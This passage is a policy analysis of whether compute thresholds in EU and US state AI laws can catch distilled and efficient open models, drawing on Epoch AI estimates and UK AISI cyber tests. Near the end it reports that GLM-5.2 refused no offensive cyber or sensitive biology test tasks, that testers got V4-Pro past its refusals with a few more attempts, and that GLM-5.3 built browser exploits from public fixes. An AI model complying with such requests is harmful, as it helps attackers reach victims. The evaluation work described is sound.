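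Even the operations that count toward a threshold may contribute very unequally to a model's abilities. R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained only by reinforcement learning, improved from about 10% to 71% on the AIME mathematics test. Epoch AI estimates that this training cost a fifth as much as the base model's pre-training. The chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 and R1 suggest nearer 5%, which would make the imbalance greater. A threshold that adds up all operations gives this stage little weight, although it produced most of the model's skill at hard mathematics.

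Adding every missing item wouldn't fix the problem, because nobody knows how much each one contributes or how they interact. A strong reward model, for example, may be of little use with a weak base model. Epoch AI still considers training compute useful for choosing which models deserve a closer look, because developers can roughly plan it in advance and auditors can check it afterwards.

### The clause New York dropped

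New York's legislature tried to include distilled models. The bill it passed in 2025 defined a frontier model as either one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing costs to train, or one made by "knowledge distillation" from such a model. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that this meant using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. The definition therefore covered models trained on the larger model's text, even without access to its probabilities.

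Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendment removed both the distillation clause and the $100 million cost test. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law doesn't cover distilled models. The amendment replaced the whole 2025 article, so no part of the distillation clause will take effect in January 2027.

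The clause might have covered few copiers anyway, because it applied only above $5 million in computing costs. Skadden describes that minimum as the cost of the distillation technique, while the National Law Review describes it as the cost of the resulting model. At the price per operation implied by V3's training, fine-tuning the 32B student on 4 billion tokens would cost about $1,200, and training its base model would cost about $5.6 million. The student would be far below the minimum on Skadden's reading and slightly above it on the National Law Review's.

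The models distilled from R1 would have been exempt in either case, because R1 was trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The bill also applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. It would probably have mainly affected the smaller models that the leading companies distil from their own large ones.

New York's regulator can still make rules under the new law, including additional reporting requirements. It could perhaps ask the developers the law already covers to say which models they distilled from. A rule that changed what counts as a frontier model would be much harder to justify, because lawmakers deliberately removed distillation from the definition.

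### A proposal to close the gap

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes two ways a developer could use distillation to avoid a threshold. It could improve a model already below the threshold by training it on another model's outputs, instead of training a larger one. Or it could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only a smaller student. The paper calls this hidden teacher "incognito".

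State laws passed since then partly deal with the hidden teacher. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations becomes a frontier developer, even without selling the model, and a large frontier developer must report on the risks of internal use. But the student that customers use would not need its own report if it was below the threshold. In the EU, a model can count as on the market if its provider uses it in an internal process that is essential to a product. A regulator could argue that training the student is such a process.

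Pistillo and Villalobos propose two ways for training-compute thresholds to account for distillation. A law could cover every student model whose teacher is above the threshold, regardless of how much computation the student's own training used. Or it could lower the threshold for distilled models in proportion to the computation that distillation saves. They estimate that distillation reduces computation by up to a factor of ten. A tenfold reduction would lower the threshold to 10²⁴ operations in the EU and 10²⁵ in the United States.

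The tenfold figure is doubtful. It rests partly on model sizes, such as that of TinyBERT, which is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher. A smaller model needs proportionally less computation only if it trains on the same number of tokens. The other examples vary widely. In one experiment, distilled models matched ordinary ones with 2.5 times less computation, while the model MiniMA used 50 times less. For models near the frontier, Epoch AI later estimated a severalfold saving, probably less than tenfold.

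The first remedy would cover too much if a small amount of copying were enough to trigger it. Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 examples from Google's Gemini to train their 32B student. If training that Gemini model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, an EU law of this kind would classify a similar university model as a systemic risk once the university released it in Europe. The second remedy would also cover the 32B student, because training its base took more than 10²⁴ FLOP, but it wouldn't cover the base model itself. By the same calculation, it would cover a 14B student whose base was trained on 18 trillion tokens, but not a 7B one.

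A minimum amount of fine-tuning would protect such projects, but it would also let most copying through. For ordinary fine-tuning, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest counting it only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They chose this figure because a known scaling law says that a model's prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. A 2% improvement, the smallest they consider statistically reliable, then requires

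0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times as much computation, or 14.4% more. For the 32B student, whose fine-tuning added 0.02%, the same law predicts an error only 0.003% lower. Yet R1's 32B student scored nearly three times as high on AIME as Alibaba's own version. A scaling law for general training on ordinary text doesn't describe what a model gains from a teacher's worked solutions.

### Teachers that are unknown, foreign or one of several

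The first remedy requires regulators to know which model was the teacher and whether it was above the threshold. The student's developer could often check the threshold fairly easily, because the three American states will require a public report on every new model above 10²⁶ operations. But a developer may not know which models generated its training data, especially if it collected the text from the web. A company that copied a model through false accounts does know, but has good reason not to name the teacher, because that would mean admitting that it broke the provider's terms. Regulators couldn't identify the teacher conclusively from similarities in style.

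If the teacher is foreign, its developer may have no duty to reveal how much computation it used. DeepSeek publishes enough to allow an estimate, which puts V4-Pro just below 10²⁵ if only pre-training counts. A European start-up that distilled from V4-Pro would need the missing post-training figure to find out whether the law applied to it, and it couldn't force DeepSeek to provide it. A regulator could assume that every teacher with undisclosed compute is above the threshold, but that would penalise the start-up for information DeepSeek chose not to publish.

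The state laws are harder to enforce against a foreign developer of a distilled model. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, they apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. But a fine is little deterrent to a company with no American assets, and people can keep using a model's weights after its developer has ignored the law.

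If a student had several teachers, the law would also need a rule for combining their training compute. Suppose that a student learns from three models that took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each. None is above the EU's threshold, so the first remedy doesn't apply, but together they took 1.8 × 10²⁵. If the law added up the teachers' totals, it would have to specify whether to include the teachers' teachers. Web data now contain text from many leading models, so if those models counted as teachers, nearly every new model could exceed the threshold.

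Dividing the teacher's training compute among everyone who uses its answers would avoid this, but the student's share would be tiny. If a teacher took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and wrote 10¹⁵ tokens over its lifetime, a student that bought 4 billion of them would be assigned 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than its own fine-tuning used. This is a sensible way to divide up the teacher's compute but a poor measure of what the student learned, because the teacher's answers are just as useful to the student when other customers buy answers too.

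Lowering the threshold for all distilled models avoids most of these difficulties, since regulators need to know only that the developer used distillation, not which model was the teacher. But most large developers use distillation, so the lower threshold would become the normal one. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 40 organisations with models above 10²⁴ FLOP and thought regulators could manage that many. The number will grow as computing gets cheaper. Crowell & Moring cite a projection that even the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP will increase from a handful today to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

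By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature any updates to the state's definitions. Under AGORA's text of SB 53, the department is to aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. A rule based on the teacher would have trouble meeting each of these aims, because a developer may choose its teachers late in training, may use several, and may be the only one who knows which they were.

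## Do training-compute thresholds still find the models that matter?

A regulator could measure a distilled model's training compute exactly and still not know whether the model can do serious harm. A compute threshold is useful only if the models above it are more likely to be dangerous than the models below it. People were already arguing about whether that is true before copying became a political issue, when both sides were thinking mainly of better algorithms.

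### The case for a crude filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend thresholds only as a first filter. In their view, a model that crosses the threshold deserves a closer look, and tests of its abilities should then determine which precautions its developer must take. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires risk assessments from every online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whether or not the platform has done any harm.

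Much of the argument for training-compute thresholds is about timing. A large training run costs millions of dollars, so a developer plans it carefully and knows in advance roughly how many operations it will take. A regulator can therefore require good security during training, when a thief could already take the weights, whereas it can't test the model's abilities until the model exists. The company that rents out the chips can also confirm how much computation the developer used without seeing the model's design or training data.

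Training cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold spares universities and start-ups. Assuming very cheap chips, Heim and Koessler estimated that a training run would cost about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶. At the cost per operation that DeepSeek reported for V3, the figures would be about $16 million and $160 million.

Transformer's late-2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that dangerous abilities no model has yet will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, because the leading developers keep scaling up. Governments most want to anticipate these abilities, such as giving an amateur real help with a biological weapon. A regulator could test every model above the threshold and raise the threshold if the tests found nothing. Without a threshold, it would have to test every new model, which Transformer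 thinks would ruin many start-ups and waste effort on thousands of harmless models.

### Where the link between compute and risk is weak

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds could soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler think she overlooks how regulators actually use thresholds, but accept that compute is a "very crude" proxy. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, lower error tends to mean more ability, and more ability tends to mean more risk. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected the four quantities, the correlation between compute and risk would be only 0.8³, or about 0.51.

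Developers also use training compute to make models cheaper to run rather than more capable. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, training data per active parameter in open models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models use about 20 times as much as a well-known scaling law from that year recommends. A larger model trained on less data would usually be more capable for the same training compute, but it would cost more to run.

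Post-training further weakens the link between training compute and capability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that it can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They still recommend leaving post-training compute out of the count, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as many operations as pre-training and developers repeat it for every new version. That advice is less sound now, because reinforcement learning takes far more computation than it used to.

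Copying most weakens their claim that thresholds are hard to evade. They reason that, with a given design and training method, a developer that uses less compute gets a less capable model, so evading the threshold also makes the model less risky. They treat algorithms as improving gradually, so regulators can adjust the threshold to keep up. But a developer can start copying at any time, and the amount of compute that copying saves varies by developer, so regulators can't correct for it by adjusting a threshold that applies to everyone.

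### Helping followers catch up, or leaders go further

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of better training methods. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less compute, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of compute yields higher performance, so leading developers can train more capable models. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) drew the same distinction for training data.

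Both effects come from the same improvement. If new methods make each operation worth E times as much as before, a developer that uses C operations has

Effective compute = E × C

If each operation yields E units of effective compute, a capability that needs K units takes K/E operations. As E rises, more developers have enough compute to reach the capability, but the developer with the most compute still has the most effective compute. In an example from Pilz and colleagues, the largest investor reaches a capability first and is well ahead again by the time a developer with a moderate budget reaches it. The leader should therefore encounter a new danger before anyone else.

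Copying has mainly an access effect. It raises E for a follower, but only for abilities that the teacher already has.

An invented example shows how this affects a threshold. A capability first appears in a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and better methods cut the compute it requires by two-thirds every year. Copying divides the requirement by a further factor m. The requirement falls below a threshold T after

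ln(3 × 10²⁶ / mT) / ln 3 years

| Saving from copying (m) | Compute a follower needs at the start | Time until it falls below 10²⁶ | Time until it falls below 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10²⁶ | 12 months | 37 months |
| 2-fold | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 4 months | 30 months |
| 5-fold | 6 × 10²⁵ | Already below | 20 months |
| 10-fold | 3 × 10²⁵ | Already below | 12 months |

A fivefold saving brings the date forward by about 18 months. For the American states' threshold of 10²⁶, the only remaining delay is then the time the follower needs to collect the text and train its model.

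### Which recent models fall below the thresholds?

DeepSeek's R1 fits this pattern. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1. The o1 estimate assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and used little compute in post-training. If that estimate is right, o1, the first reasoning model, was above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and DeepSeek released a rival below the threshold within months.

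The table lists other models. Most of the compute figures come from Epoch AI, and all the scores are from its Capabilities Index. The last three compute figures use the rule of six operations per active parameter per token.

| Model | Release | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Thresholds crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | EU |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Closed | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 | EU |
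| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Closed | 1.5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 143 | EU and states |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | Open | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142 | None |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147 | EU and states |
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | Open | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 146 | None |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 | EU |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Open | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 141 | None |
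| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 | None |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | Open | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 145 | None |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | None |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | Open | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | – | None |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Open | About 2 × 10²⁵ | – | EU |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | Open | 1.6 to 3.2 × 10²⁴ | – | None |

The figure for Kimi K3 is the least certain of the three. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 104 billion active parameters. If Moonshot trained it on 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did with V4-Pro, its training compute would be 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If Moonshot used the 15.5 trillion tokens that *Kimi K2* (2025) reports for an earlier model, the figure would be 9.7 × 10²⁴, just under the EU's threshold. K3 would need 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶.

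None of the open models in the table comes close to the states' threshold, and only K3 is likely to exceed the EU's. Yet several of them are more capable than older models that do exceed it. Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4 and took about a quarter of the compute to train. It scores about the same as Grok 4, which may have taken 86 times as much compute as K2.5. Differences of a few points mean little, because Epoch AI's uncertainty range for most of these models is about 10 points wide.

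DeepSeek's updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score three months later with about an eighth of the compute. The US agencies list Claude 3.7 among the models that DeepSeek copied, so copying may explain part of this result. But OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored nearly as high with similar compute, and nobody accuses OpenAI of copying a rival's model. High ability for little compute is therefore not evidence of unauthorised distillation.

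Better methods are also quickly weakening the link between compute and ability. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that its base model performs as well as V4-Pro's, with 8 or 16 billion active parameters instead of 49 billion. The compute figure in the table assumes the same 33 trillion tokens. With 16 billion active parameters, the model would need 104 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek partly credits better selection of training data. It compared the models before post-training, so fine-tuning on a rival's answers can't explain the gain, but the pre-training data could include text from other models.

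Moonshot AI similarly says in its *Kimi K3* launch announcement that new designs and training methods made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. Compute thresholds would therefore miss a growing number of capable models even if all copying stopped.

A regulator can't reliably solve this by inferring a model's compute from its test scores. Epoch AI does this for some developers that publish too little. It has identified 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, mostly from before mid-2025, and another 22 that might be above it. Its estimates from scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen2.5 72B, the estimate was 1.5 × 10²⁵, above the EU's threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, below it. The method would probably be wrong more often for distilled models, because their scores partly reflect compute that somebody else used.

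### How quickly cyber abilities appear below the thresholds

General scores don't show how soon a dangerous ability spreads. The best evidence on that concerns cyberattacks, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open models with earlier closed ones. One test was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. The other was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours in total.

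| Open model | Test | Closest earlier closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Separate tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Separate tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Network attack | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. It considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance, so their true lag may be slightly shorter.

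V4-Pro is the more useful of the two for judging thresholds because DeepSeek published enough to calculate its pre-training compute. Anthropic hasn't published a figure for Opus 4.5. If Opus 4.5 took as much compute as Epoch AI's guess for Opus 4, V4-Pro matched it on the separate tasks with a fifteenth of the compute. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, five months of progress would account for a factor of only 1.6, leaving a factor of nearly ten unexplained. At the low end of Epoch AI's range for Opus 4, the unexplained factor is about three. Copying could explain part of this, as could a more efficient design or a test on which Opus's extra ability makes little difference.

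On this evidence, a narrow cyber ability can spread from a leading model to one trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP in about five months, while the ability to carry out a long attack takes more than seven. For the states' threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the delay can be as short as four months, because GLM-5.2 is almost certainly below it.

The lag may be different for later models. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warns that its results can't be used to predict how soon open models will match them. In October, Epoch AI found that the best open model, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch's index of cyber ability. AISI and Epoch used different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap had widened since July.

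A model can be dangerous before it matches the leading models. Epoch AI also had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but hadn't yet reached users. Such fixes reveal the flaws they repair, and GLM-5.3 used them to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

### Finding the first model, or every model

A threshold can help a regulator find the first model with a dangerous ability, or every model that has it. Copying undermines the first purpose much less than the second, because a developer that depends on answers from a leader's model will seldom be first with a new ability. However, Epoch AI points out that catching up by copying can make it easier to overtake the leader later by other means.

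The threshold still has to be low enough to include the leader. Epoch AI estimates that o1 and GPT-5 each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so the threshold that the American states later chose would have missed o1, the first reasoning model. The EU's lower threshold would have included it. The first model that Epoch AI puts above 10²⁶ FLOP is xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, after o1.

Finding every model with a given ability is much harder, because the threshold has to keep falling. Suppose that 10²⁶ FLOP is the right threshold today and that better methods cut the compute needed for the same ability to a third each year. After two years, the threshold would have to be 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to cover every model with that ability, or 2.2 × 10²⁴ if copying also cuts the compute needed by a factor of five. Training the base model of the 32B student discussed earlier took more compute than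 the lower of these thresholds, so the law would also cover many models from universities and small companies.

A regulator that wants to test only the leading models has to raise the threshold rather than lower it. Heim and Koessler report that the compute behind notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, the threshold would have to rise to 1.6 × 10²⁷ after two years. That is 720 times the threshold needed to cover every copy, so no single threshold can serve both purposes.

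The EU already faces a choice about whether to raise its threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass 10²⁵ FLOP. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it hadn't committed to doing so. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that the Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy and may change its approach. If the EU raised the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP to focus on the leaders, Kimi K3 would no longer be covered automatically.

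Finding the first model with a dangerous capability also helps protect against its copies. If tests show a leading model can carry out a new kind of attack, governments and companies have perhaps four to seven months to prepare before an open model can do the same. Faster copying shortens that time, so regulators would need to test leading models earlier, preferably before release.

### What copying does to the alternatives

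Copying undermines capability tests the least, because they measure what a model can do however it learned to do it. The test questions should be private, since copied models may do especially well on public ones. Cost is a smaller obstacle than Transformer suggests, at least for automated tests. At the prices AISI gives, ten attempts at its simulated network attack would cost about $460 with GLM-5.2 and $12 with V4-Pro. Designing good tests and interpreting the results cost much more, especially in biology, where a test may need laboratory experts.

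Timing is a bigger problem. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 only after Moonshot had published its weights, when nobody could withdraw the model. A law could require developers to run cheap tests before releasing any model above a low compute threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, and to run a full evaluation if the results were worrying. This rule would cover most of the large models in the table, but it would work only if foreign developers complied.

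Some versions of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models with abilities similar to those of a model above the compute threshold. Transformer calls this "a bit of a fudge" but says it may be necessary. Such a clause would cover copies, but developers would need a clear definition of "similar" and would have to know before release whether their models met it.

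A threshold can also rise as frontier models use more compute. If the law covered every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest known training run, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Every open model in the table would fall below it, and copies would fall further below as the leaders' training runs grew.

Measuring distance from the frontier by ability works better. In May 2026, the highest score in Epoch AI's data was 159, for GPT-5.5 Pro. A rule covering every model within 10 points of the best would have included Kimi K2.6, at 152, and GLM-5.1, at 150. But K2.6 would drop out, despite being no less dangerous, once the best model gained little more than two points, which takes about two months if the frontier advances 14 points a year. A relative rule is useful for finding new dangers, but a fixed standard of ability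 is better for tracking a known one.

Rules could apply to companies instead of models. A company that spent more than a certain amount on AI research would have to assess all its models, including a small one distilled from a large model it never released. This would cover the leaders well, and developers couldn't avoid it by splitting their work into smaller training runs. But copying lets a follower spend less, so it could fall below a threshold set for the leaders. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The rule also wouldn't cover a small group that downloads an open model and fine-tunes it for attacks.

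H.R. 8283, a bill in the US Congress, would make copying the trigger for sanctions, however little compute the copier had used. This would reach copiers that every compute threshold misses, but the trigger wouldn't depend on how dangerous the model is. A company could face sanctions over a harmless translation model, while one that developed a dangerous model independently would not.

Safeguards at the point of harm don't depend on who trained a model or how. They matter more for open models because the safeguards inside those models are weak. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks in its tests. V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, but AISI usually needed only a few more attempts to get it to do them.

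In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* interprets the warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities out of the wrong hands. In the Firefox case, the direct remedy is to deliver fixes to users sooner after publishing them, which would protect users equally well against GLM-5.3, a closed model or a human attacker.

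These defences put much of the burden on possible victims instead of AI developers. A hospital with old equipment may be unable to install a fix within days, or even within the few months before an open model catches up. Governments also have to know which harm to guard against, so they still need somebody to test the most advanced models for abilities nobody has seen before.
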